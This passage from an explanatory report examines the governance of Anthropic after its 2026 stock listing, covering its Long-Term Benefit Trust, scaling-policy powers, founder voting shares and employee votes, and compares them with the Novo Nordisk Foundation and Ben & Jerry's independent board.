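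All four directors chosen had run large organisations or held senior posts in them, but none was an AI safety researcher. Narasimhan had taken more than 35 new medicines through regulators, which is relevant to deciding when a risky product is ready. A board can get technical advice from staff, but directors without safety expertise may struggle to recognise when that advice reflects what management wants to hear. The trustees' own backgrounds might have made up for this, but by then the Trust had lost its best-known safety researcher.

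### Nine trustees in three years

| Trustee | Background | Served | Why they left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 | |
| Jason Matheny | Ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research group | Until December 2023 | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Until April 2024 | Took a post at the US AI Safety Institute |
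| Kanika Bahl | Runs the development charity Evidence Action | Until January 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Ran the charity Effective Ventures US | Until January 2026 | End of term |
| Richard Fontaine | Runs the Center for a New American Security | Since June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January to August 2026 | Took a job at Anthropic |
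| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 | |

After Christiano left, the Trust had three members for more than a year, until Fontaine joined. When it elected Narasimhan, it again had three members, two of whom had served for less than a year. By late October 2026 it had four members and one vacancy. Frequent turnover makes it harder for part-time trustees to learn enough about the company to disagree with its management, whose leaders have been there since 2021.

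The trustees' expertise has also changed. Anthropic originally described a group with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The newer trustees have expertise in courts, central banking, defence and large scientific projects, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. Nobody with comparable technical experience has replaced Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

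Cuéllar's departure raises the clearest question about independence, because within seven months he went from overseeing Anthropic's leaders to working for one of them. He joined the Trust on 21 January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) reported that he planned to return to Stanford University that summer. On 4 August the company named him its first chief global affairs officer, and it confirmed that he had left the Trust to take the job. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy as Trump tensions* (Dastin, 2026).

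The bar on financial interests deals with what trustees own, but a future salary can influence a trustee as much as a shareholding. While Cuéllar was a trustee, the Trust elected at least one of the directors who oversee his new boss. His move does not show that he went easy on the company, since someone who has led a major foreign-policy institute is an obvious choice for such a job, and he left the Trust when he took it. A rule barring trustees from working for Anthropic for some years after they leave would remove the temptation of a future job, though it might also put off good candidates.

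Bernanke's appointment mixes oversight with company work to a lesser degree. Anthropic announced that he would contribute to its economic research as well as serve as a trustee. Working with its economists should help him understand the business, but it also means the Trust may have to judge work he contributed to.

The trustees have spoken warmly about the company in public. Shah said that the Trust's job was to appoint directors who would balance Anthropic's duties to stockholders with its mission. When Robinson left, he praised the leaders' commitment to safety and said it had endured as the company grew. These remarks are weak evidence of how the trustees behave in private, because they come from Anthropic's own press announcements, where nobody would expect to read about an argument with management. Trustees who had just won such an argument might also prefer not to mention it.

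### What the scaling policy added

The Trust's most specific powers over safety come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

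This makes it important to distinguish total risk from marginal risk, the amount one company adds to an existing danger. Suppose a new Claude model could help a skilled team make a biological weapon, but a rival already sells an equally helpful model. The total danger is serious, but Anthropic could argue that its release would add little to it. A company could use that argument to justify almost any release as long as it had a less careful competitor.

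If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk in deciding to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The trustees can therefore refuse directly, whereas their power over the board only lets them choose directors and hope that those directors will refuse.

Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, also improved the trustees' access to information. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. It must now brief the trustees regularly, and they can request an outside review of a Risk Report (Anthropic 2026). They also approve the company's choice of reviewers, so management cannot pick a friendly one on its own. This narrows the information gap that Aghion and Tirole described, because trustees with demanding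 jobs elsewhere can get an independent opinion without running the tests themselves.

These powers are easier to take away than the Class T share. They come from a voluntary policy, which Anthropic issued in five versions between February and July 2026, and changing a company policy does not ordinarily require a vote of 85% of the stock. The April revision expanded the trustees' powers, which a later revision could reduce. The trustees' best protection would be a board majority willing to vote against such a change, but in October they were still one director short of a majority.

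## November 2026: Anthropic's listing and the founders' controlling share

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, put the expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, which would make Anthropic the most valuable PBC in the world. The Trust kept its power to elect most of the directors. But the seven founders received a new share with just over half the votes on most other shareholder decisions, and employees received stock that gives them a say in some of the Trust's choices of director.

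### The five classes of stock

The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
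| F | The founders' company, which holds the only share | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | None |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes most directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few governance matters | None |

Classes F, T and E work like the $10 share in *Lehrman v. Cohen*, which carried a vote but almost no claim on the company's money. Class N, by contrast, lets Amazon and Google own valuable stakes in a company they supply and compete with, without voting on who runs it. If either sells its Class N stock to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and gain votes. Those votes come out of the 49.9% shared by all Class A holders, so the sale dilutes other investors' votes but not the founders' 50.1%.

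The founders' votes are now almost independent of how much of Anthropic they own. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. It also equates 846.8 million shares with about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company. A founder could give away up to 98% and still keep a say in the controlling vote. If all seven did that, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic and cast 50.1% of the general votes.

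Anthropic needed its existing shareholders to approve this arrangement and sought their approval before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Investors who had put in billions of dollars could therefore refuse it.

### Who elects the seven directors

| Seats | Directors in October 2026 | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
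|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Common stockholders | General vote, with 50.1% held by the founders |
| 1 | Yasmin Razavi | Preferred investors | General vote, with 50.1% held by the founders |
| 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and a vacancy | The Trust | The Trust |

The biggest change is that the founders can now choose all three directors whom the Trust does not elect. Preferred investors used to have their own director in the third seat. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A stock that they generally cannot affect a shareholder vote or an election "regardless of how they vote".

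Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the founders' 50.1% and the Trust's four of seven board seats apply to different votes, so comparing them would be a mistake. The founders and the Trust together choose the whole board, but the founders cannot use their Class F share to elect or remove the Trust's directors, and the Trust cannot use its Class T share to vote on a shareholder proposal.

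The prospectus also rules out any role for the trustees in daily management or setting strategy. They can influence some releases through the scaling policy, but otherwise they have to work through the directors they elect. It is less clear how much those directors decide. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Under Delaware's default rule, the board manages the company and so could claim that decision, but it would first have to know the decision was pending. It would most likely find out through its safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The Trust apparently elected both.

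### How the founders use their share

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can decide how to cast the 50.1% (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so the Amodeis need two of the other five. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

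If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders. If Class A votes divide 60% to 40% in favour of a proposal, for example, the Class F votes do too, and the result is the same as if Class F did not exist. This should seldom happen while all seven founders are members and willing to vote, because seven yes-or-no votes cannot tie. With six members, a three-three split would leave the decision to Class A holders, which gives the founders a good reason to settle their arguments in private.

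The votes attached to ordinary shares matter when the founders are deadlocked. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the prospectus's 33 exhibits include two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. These extra votes make no difference when four founders agree, but if the founders are split, they give him more influence over the result than his own holding would.

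Class F lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Five founders would have to leave or die first, which could take decades. Issuing new stock cannot dilute the founders' share in the meantime. Control could also become more concentrated before it ends, because if only three members remained, two of them would form a majority.

After that, public shareholders would elect three directors and the Trust would still elect four, since Class T has no expiry date. The board would also be split into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. Most large American companies have dropped such staggered terms because they make directors less responsive to shareholders. Staggered terms also slow hostile takeovers. If the Trust's special share were also gone, a hostile buyer would have to win two annual elections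 to gain a majority on a seven-member board. Reuters linked this defence to Anthropic's long-standing worry that authoritarians could gain control of powerful AI.

### The employee vote

The prospectus says the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove its directors, with an exception for "designated" directors. If the trustees want to appoint a designated director, or remove one without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of employees.

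In company law, cause for removing a director usually means something like fraud or serious neglect of duty. Removing a director who had attended every meeting but honestly disagreed with the trustees about a model's safety would therefore be "without cause". This makes disputes about the mission the most likely to end up with the employees.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq ordinarily requires listed companies to have independent directors choose nominees, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board. The Trust's power over the board therefore legally allows her to sit on a committee that can challenge the Trust. She may not have the deciding vote there, but the committee would be a more convincing safeguard against bad trustees if none of its members worked for the executives whom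 the trustees are meant to oversee.

There is a good case for consulting employees. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff could object to the dismissal of Sam Altman only by threatening to leave, and a ballot would have let them disagree without endangering the company. Anthropic's employees also know much more about its models than part-time trustees do. If the trustees chose an incompetent director, or a faction captured the Trust, staff would probably notice before anyone outside.

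The same employees have interests that the Trust was created to counter. Many own stock that would lose value if a new director voted to hold back a profitable model, and their careers depend on the executives. Anthropic has reduced two other risks by giving co-founders no Class E stock and by taking it away from employees who join a competitor, which prevents a rival from gaining votes by recruiting Anthropic's staff. But the second rule also takes the vote from a researcher who leaves over safety and finds work at another AI company.

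The check could affect the Trust even without a vote. Trustees who expect to lose an employee vote may choose a candidate whom the founders already like. Outsiders would have no way to distinguish this from trustees and management agreeing about who would make a good director.

### Replacing the chief executive over a safety dispute

Suppose an outside review finds that Anthropic cannot reliably monitor the Claude models that do much of its research. The trustees want to pause that work, and Dario Amodei refuses. Such a dispute would concern a central part of the business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as putting AI that helps build better AI at the core of the company's plan, and as warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it.

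The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, so they take the matter to the directors they elected. At first the other founders and the employees stay neutral.

| Step | Who votes | Who can block it | Shortest likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dismiss the chief executive | The board, where four of seven votes are enough by default | Any one of the Trust's four directors, if the other three directors are opposed | One day |
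| 2. Replace a Trust director who refuses | The trustees, using the Class T share | The nominating committee, if the director or the replacement is designated | One day, with a candidate ready |
| 3. Settle the committee's objection | Employees | A sufficient number of employees | Ten days or more, if it takes a shareholders' meeting |
| 4. Vote again on the dismissal | The new board | Any one of the Trust's four directors, as before | One day |

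If all four of the Trust's directors agree with the trustees, they could replace the chief executive within a day. Shareholders don't vote on the choice of chief executive, and the employee vote applies only to changes of director. The bylaws could require a larger majority, as OpenAI's now do, in which case the four would also need the vote of at least one of the founders' directors.

An empty seat, like the one the Trust had in October, would make the motion much harder to pass. The vote could end three to three, and a tied motion fails even without Amodei's casting vote. The trustees would have to fill the vacancy first.

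Replacing a reluctant director takes longer if the nominating committee objects. Delaware law normally requires 10 to 60 days' notice of a shareholders' meeting, so a contested change could easily take a month or two. A listed company must also announce the departure of a director or chief executive within four business days, so customers, partners and shareholders would learn of the conflict while employees were still deciding how to vote.

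Even a successful dismissal would leave Amodei on the board. Anthropic's directors can remove an executive but not a fellow director, and his seat is one of the three that the founders control. He could still attend meetings where the board supervised his successor. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, removed Altman from their board, and he stayed off it for almost four months.

If the founders and most employees oppose the dismissal from the start, the Trust's four directors still have the same formal authority as before, provided they are in place and united. The founders can vote their 50.1% against any shareholder proposal that supports the decision, but they can't remove the directors who made it. They could replace only the other three, who were already outnumbered.

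If one of the four hesitates, the trustees are in serious trouble. They try to replace the hesitant director, but the committee refuses and employees vote with the founders. If the seat is a designated one, removing somebody else or nominating another person would meet the same obstacle. After two months, Amodei would still be chief executive, and everyone would know that the trustees had tried to replace him and failed. So the trustees' strength in a crisis depends mainly on whom they chose beforehand. They would need four directors who understand the safety question and are willing to lose money over it, and they would need them on the board before the founders and employees have a reason to object.

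A lawful dismissal might still fail in practice, as OpenAI's did. Anthropic's researchers could resign, and its contracts would make a pause expensive. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company had about $895 billion of computing commitments. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Rijo also reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic has blacked out in the published contract. A three-month pause might lose the company none of that funding or a great deal of it, and only people who have seen the targets could tell the trustees which.

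Anthropic had more room to resist than OpenAI did in 2023. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, so a board that lost its investors' confidence would not run out of money within weeks. But the cash would cover only about a seventh of the commitments, and a new chief executive could not spend it on research if the researchers had left.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as Class F lasts, and that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. The worked case supports this for a designated director, because the trustees cannot make the change they want if the nominating committee sides with the founders and the employees agree.

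The claim is too broad if it means that the two groups can reverse any decision by the Trust's directors. They have no vote on a release, a training run or the dismissal of an executive. The founders also need the nominating committee to start the process, and the whole board ordinarily chooses that committee's members. Four directors might be able to replace them, unless the charter or another agreement protects their positions. The employee vote can block a change, but it doesn't let the founders put their own candidate in the Trust's seat.

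According to Stokel-Walker, any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. That suggests a higher bar for changing or abolishing the Trust than for the employee vote on a single director. Anthropic filed the agreements that govern the Trust and Founder LLC with its prospectus, as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2, so the documents that critics had requested since 2024 are now public.

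The earlier override could not remain unchanged after the listing, because one of its two routes relied partly on separate votes by holders of preferred stock, and none of the five classes of stock in the prospectus is preferred.

Class F also changes how many Class A votes a supermajority requires. Under a rule that keeps the other route's 85% threshold and counts the founders' share, supporters who have the founders' backing start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of Class A votes. If the founders are opposed, even unanimous Class A holders would reach only 49.9%. If the founders are deadlocked, their share is split in the same proportion as the Class A vote, so supporters need 85% of Class A. Investors therefore cannot reach any supermajority that counts the founders' share against the founders' wishes, whatever the exact percentage.

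This protects the Trust from the threat that most worried its early critics, that large investors would abolish it when it cost them money. It offers less protection from the founders. Under a rule like this one, they still need other shareholders to join them in weakening the Trust, as they did before the listing, but they now start with more than half of the votes required. The Trust's separate class vote on harmful charter amendments would help only if the documents contain no other way to end the Trust, so the terms of the trust agreement matter as much as the powers of its share.

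The prospectus also covers the possibility that Class T no longer exists or that someone with no commitment to the mission has obtained it. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. This offers some protection, but little more than the ordinary duty to balance interests, which the founders created the Trust to strengthen.

### Why Anthropic chose this structure, and what others made of it

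Anthropic justified the founders' control by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It said that the rules for ending the special shares would "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Its concern is understandable, because once anyone could buy the stock, a fund that wanted faster growth might have won the three general seats, put pressure on management through shareholder proposals, and looked for one sympathetic director among the Trust's four. Class F blocks the first two.

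The argument works as long as the founders remain committed to the mission, but it leaves open who would correct them if they were wrong. The Trust can still outvote the founders on the board, though they will have half the shareholder votes, a seat on the nominating committee and the loyalty of much of the staff.

Frazier called the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". He also thought that leaving such decisions to five trustees was a gamble on their character. He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could have helped preserve the mission, or could raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Only one of those first trustees, the chairman Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving at the listing, but the others chose his current fellow trustees.

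Mowshowitz was more critical. He thought the Trust looked well suited to corporate governance but poorly suited to AI safety, which fits the backgrounds of its recent appointees. He also thought the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus is a weak guide to that willingness, because the company wrote it to sell shares and its lawyers had to avoid promises that investors could sue over. Still, a new shareholder who had read it would have some reason to feel misled if Anthropic gave up a year's growth to make its models safer.

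Big investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years, but they keep buying shares in companies that have them. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This difference may reflect bargaining power more than good management, because a company that everyone wants to own can insist on terms that a weaker one could not.

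Those precedents cover only the founders' control of Anthropic. Buyers of Meta's stock accept a founder's control because they expect the founder to want a higher share price, as they do. Buyers of Anthropic's stock have accepted both the founders' control and a board majority chosen by trustees who may own no shares. Their purchases show that they thought the stock was worth the price on those terms, and perhaps that they did not expect the Trust to cost them much.

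The listing gave small shareholders one new power. Those with at least $2 million of stock can now sue over how the directors balance interests. An investor could use this right to challenge the delay of a model, and a safety campaign could buy enough shares to challenge a rushed release, though neither suit would be easy to win.

### The public benefit fund

Shortly before filing its prospectus, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The fund received 846.8 million Class N shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth about $75 billion, a little under half the value of the OpenAI Foundation's interest in OpenAI at the end of 2025.

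The announcement, dated 18 October, left open who would govern the fund, according to *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an editorial from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. It also mentioned further contributions in steps of 2%, without specifying 2% of what. Lichtenberg describes the fund as Anthropic's own. If the company's board controls it, the Trust's directors could have the deciding say over its spending when all four of their seats are full. If management controls it, the founders would gain a very large source of patronage among the charities, universities and policy groups that might otherwise criticise the company.

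The fund's Class N shares carry no votes, so whoever runs the fund gets no say in Anthropic through them. Anthropic's trustees, unlike the OpenAI Foundation's directors, have no endowment of company shares to protect. Giving them control of the fund would make it more independent of management, but they would then be responsible for $75 billion in shares and have a reason to want the price to rise.

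## What older companies controlled by foundations and trusts show

The custodian bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic are too new to show whether such control can last for decades, but older arrangements offer some evidence. Foundations have controlled some large European companies for about a century, and Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, has had a separate board to protect its social mission since 2000.

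### Danish industrial foundations

An industrial foundation is a private nonprofit whose main asset is a controlling stake in a business. Such foundations control Bosch in Germany, Tata in India and Rolex in Switzerland, but Denmark has enough of them for statistical research. Families give their companies to foundations for reasons such as having no suitable heir, wanting to avoid a quarrel or saving tax.

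*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with those with other kinds of owners. The foundations were much more stable owners. Their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less, scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment, and were more likely to survive. Foundation-owned companies tend to be about as profitable as conventional ones, but grow more slowly and take less risk.

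IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* compares foundation-owned, family-owned and investor-owned firms in 28 countries. It reports that the foundation-owned firms scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than conventional ones on environmental, social and governance ratings, and stayed financially competitive. This is closer to evidence about missions, though the ratings depend heavily on what companies disclose about themselves.

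Selection could explain much of the difference in survival. A founder with a failing business is more likely to sell it or close it than to build a foundation around it. Suppose 100 sound companies each have a 90% chance of lasting twenty years, and 100 fragile ones each have a 50% chance. Families give 50 of the sound companies to foundations and none of the fragile ones. About 90% of the foundation-owned companies will survive, compared with 63% of the rest, even if foundation ownership has no effect.

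Takeovers could also distort the comparison. A foundation with most of the votes can refuse every bid, whereas an ordinary company may be absorbed by a larger one because it was doing well. Researchers could separate these explanations by following companies before and after they passed to a foundation, and comparing them with similar companies whose families kept or sold them.

The Danish research also had funders with a stake in its findings. *Corrigendum* (2019), by Thomsen and colleagues, added that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped pay for the project, a fact the original article had left out. The funding doesn't justify dismissing the findings, but it makes replication by other researchers more important.

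Even if foundation ownership makes companies last, their survival would not show that foundations keep them to a mission. A foundation that approved everything management proposed could own a stable, profitable company for a hundred years. Cases in which a custodian body disagreed with a board or owner are more informative.

### Novo Nordisk: a foundation with most of the votes

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the diabetes and obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. The foundation owns a little over a quarter of the shares but has more than 70% of the votes (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). The company's growth slowed after years of rapid expansion, and in 2025 it appointed a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, and began cutting thousands of jobs.

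The Foundation also wanted to replace many of the directors, while the existing board proposed adding a few people with new skills and keeping some continuity. On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides had failed to agree. Given the Foundation's "control of the majority of votes", the directors had called a shareholders' meeting to elect a new board. Seven of the twelve directors, including the chair and vice chair, would not stand again. The other five were Kasim Kutay, whom the company did not class as independent, and four directors elected by employees.

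At the meeting 24 days later, shareholders elected four new directors, as Novo Nordisk (2025) reported, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, the Foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, also became the company's chair. Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* reports that Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained and that CalSTRS, a Californian teachers' pension fund, voted against the new directors. According to the same article, the Foundation holds 77% of the votes, so it would have won even if every other shareholder had voted no.

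One analyst called the intervention "a bit of a coup", according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*. Sørensen disliked the word but told investors that the Foundation did not want to govern this way in future. He promised to look after all shareholders' interests and planned to stay for two or three years. During that time he would lead both the company and the Foundation that oversees it, as Bret Taylor does at OpenAI.

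The Foundation's votes settled the dispute, and its decision was not reversed, unlike the OpenAI directors' decision to dismiss Sam Altman. But the Foundation had a much easier task. It supported Doustdar and his plans, so staff had no popular chief executive to defend. It also wanted faster growth, as most other investors presumably did.

The Foundation's purposes rarely put it in conflict with investors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) lists four purposes: providing a stable basis for the company's business and research, supporting medical research, supporting hospital research on diabetes in Denmark, and supporting scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The last three need a steady flow of money from the company. The Foundation would have faced a harder test if it had told the company to sell its obesity drugs at cost. Investors and managers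 would have had good reason to resist, and nobody knows how long the Foundation would have held out.

### Ben & Jerry's: a board with a contract

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive causes part of the business. By 1999 the company's shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to leave the social mission to an independent board.

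Under the terms Fried and Reiter describe, the board had eleven seats, two of them for Unilever's appointees. Independent directors held the other nine. They chose their own successors and could be removed only at the request of a majority of them. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and it could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably thought would damage that integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all the staff ultimately answered.

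For about twenty years the two sides kept their disagreements private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. Then in July 2021 the board decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The chief executive also promised that the brand would stay in Israel in some other way. The board told NBC News that it had not agreed to this.

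Israeli law prevented Zinger from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements. Several American states sold their Unilever shares or bonds under laws against boycotting Israel, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by permanently handing over the rights needed to run the business in Israel and the West Bank. The settlement left the directors, who had tried to end sales in the West Bank, without the power to stop them.

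The board sued Unilever and won a settlement in December 2022, but much of what it gained depended on Unilever's cooperation. For example, Unilever would pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, unless it reasonably objected to them. Unilever did object, and in March 2024 an arbitrator ruled that its first refusal was reasonable. The board sued again that November, alleging that Unilever had blocked its public statements about Gaza, and later added a complaint about statements on Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring the board.

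Unilever also controlled the money. In June 2025, after a dispute over an audit, it stopped paying about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity linked to the board. A year later the charity warned that its operations were at risk (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). By then Unilever had moved its ice-cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which said it was "firmly committed" to funding the charity.

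Magnum then amended the bylaws in December 2025 to limit independent directors to nine years on the board, including years already served. Mittal and two others immediately became ineligible. The remaining independent directors had to sign Magnum's code of conduct but resigned instead, leaving only the two company appointees. The independent directors had a contractual right to choose their successors, but none remained on the board to use it.

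In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the board's ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*), but acknowledged that this was in tension with the authority the merger agreement gave the board. The directors may still sue on their own behalf over missed payments and the new eligibility rules (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*), so they could still win the dispute over their seats.

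Within days, the company named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace the charity. Cohen called the appointments improper, but a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Magnum has also accused Mittal of fostering a toxic culture (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

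| | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Ben & Jerry's independent board |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of its power | Most shareholder votes | Agreements with the owner |
| Who chooses the chief executive | The board the Foundation elects | The owner |
| Source of money | Its own investments | The owner |
| Outcome | Replaced most of the company's board | Lost all its independent directors |

The Novo Nordisk Foundation could use its votes without anyone's cooperation. The Ben & Jerry's directors had detailed written rights, but the owner employed the staff, paid the bills and could change the bylaws. When the owner disputed those rights, the directors had to go to court, which ruled that they could not bring most of their claims.

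The AI companies' custodian bodies hold some powers through stock and others through contracts or company policies. OpenAI's Class N stock and Anthropic's Class T share let their holders elect directors, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's votes do. The powers of OpenAI's safety committee rest partly on a contract with the company, and those of Anthropic's trustees over risky releases rest on a company policy. A determined management could dispute what the contract or policy covers, as Unilever disputed the powers of Ben & Jerry's board. But OpenAI's Foundation is better protected than that board was, because it can veto bylaws that disproportionately harm its special stock, and two attorneys general can enforce its agreements.

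### The argument that guardians can do too much

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, wrote a paper about "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They found only three companies that combined such guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflicted with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

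A company can pay its managers for raising profits, but it has no comparable way to reward guardians for benefiting society, because nobody can measure the benefit well enough. Investors cannot dismiss the guardians either. Most critics expect the guardians to do too little. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence*, for example, uses the term "amoral drift", coined by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, for the way market pressure gradually destroys a company's social mission.

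Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. Because nobody holds guardians to account, they can take a drastic step that hurts investors and sets back their own mission. They call this combination "double trouble" and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk".

Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors endangered investors' money in November 2023, apparently at least partly because the directors thought Altman was neglecting safety. Altman kept his job, and safety-minded researchers such as Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter argue that the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk to investors, because directors who choose their own successors still control the business and may, or sometimes must, put the mission ahead of profit.

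They give little weight to the investors' new power to remove some OpenAI directors, because the Foundation chooses the replacements. But they read the charter as requiring votes from only two-thirds of the shares that the Foundation does not own. On that reading, the Foundation cannot use its 26% stake to block a removal. If the Foundation could vote too, investors would need about 90% of the other shares.

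Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis at OpenAI soon. The current directors were presumably chosen to behave differently, and slowing OpenAI down would do less good now that it has strong competitors. Engineers could also take an abandoned project elsewhere. But they expect the risk to grow over the decades as successors replace these directors; when Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, nobody foresaw that the two would fight over Israel.

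Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's arrangement safer for investors. Its trustees can weigh profit against the mission, and they elect only a majority of the board. At the time of the paper, they also faced a "kill switch", the supermajority override. Fried and Reiter accept that the override makes the trustees less able to protect the public, but they doubt that investors would use it "when humanity is actually at risk". This assumes that investors would recognise the danger, but in a dispute over safety, people often disagree about whether the danger is real.

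In June 2026 Fortune covered the paper under the headline claim that Wall Street could veto Anthropic's safety mission. The article, *Harvard Law* by Gioino (2026), quotes Fried as expecting trustees to "back off" if investors strongly opposed their plans. The headline is now outdated, because the founders' new voting share lets them block any supermajority vote in which it counts. The planned listing will test Fried's other prediction, that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreements if those agreements made its shares hard to sell at a reasonable price.

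The paper's main weakness is that its two failures seem better explained by the guardians having too little power. The Ben & Jerry's directors got the opposite of what they wanted because Unilever could overrule them. OpenAI's directors had to back down because staff could leave for Microsoft. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had enough votes to carry out its decision, and it was neither overruled nor forced to back down. Fried and Reiter suggest in a footnote that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, which fits this explanation. A body that might lose a fight should be careful about starting one, but that does not mean investors should be able to abolish the body.

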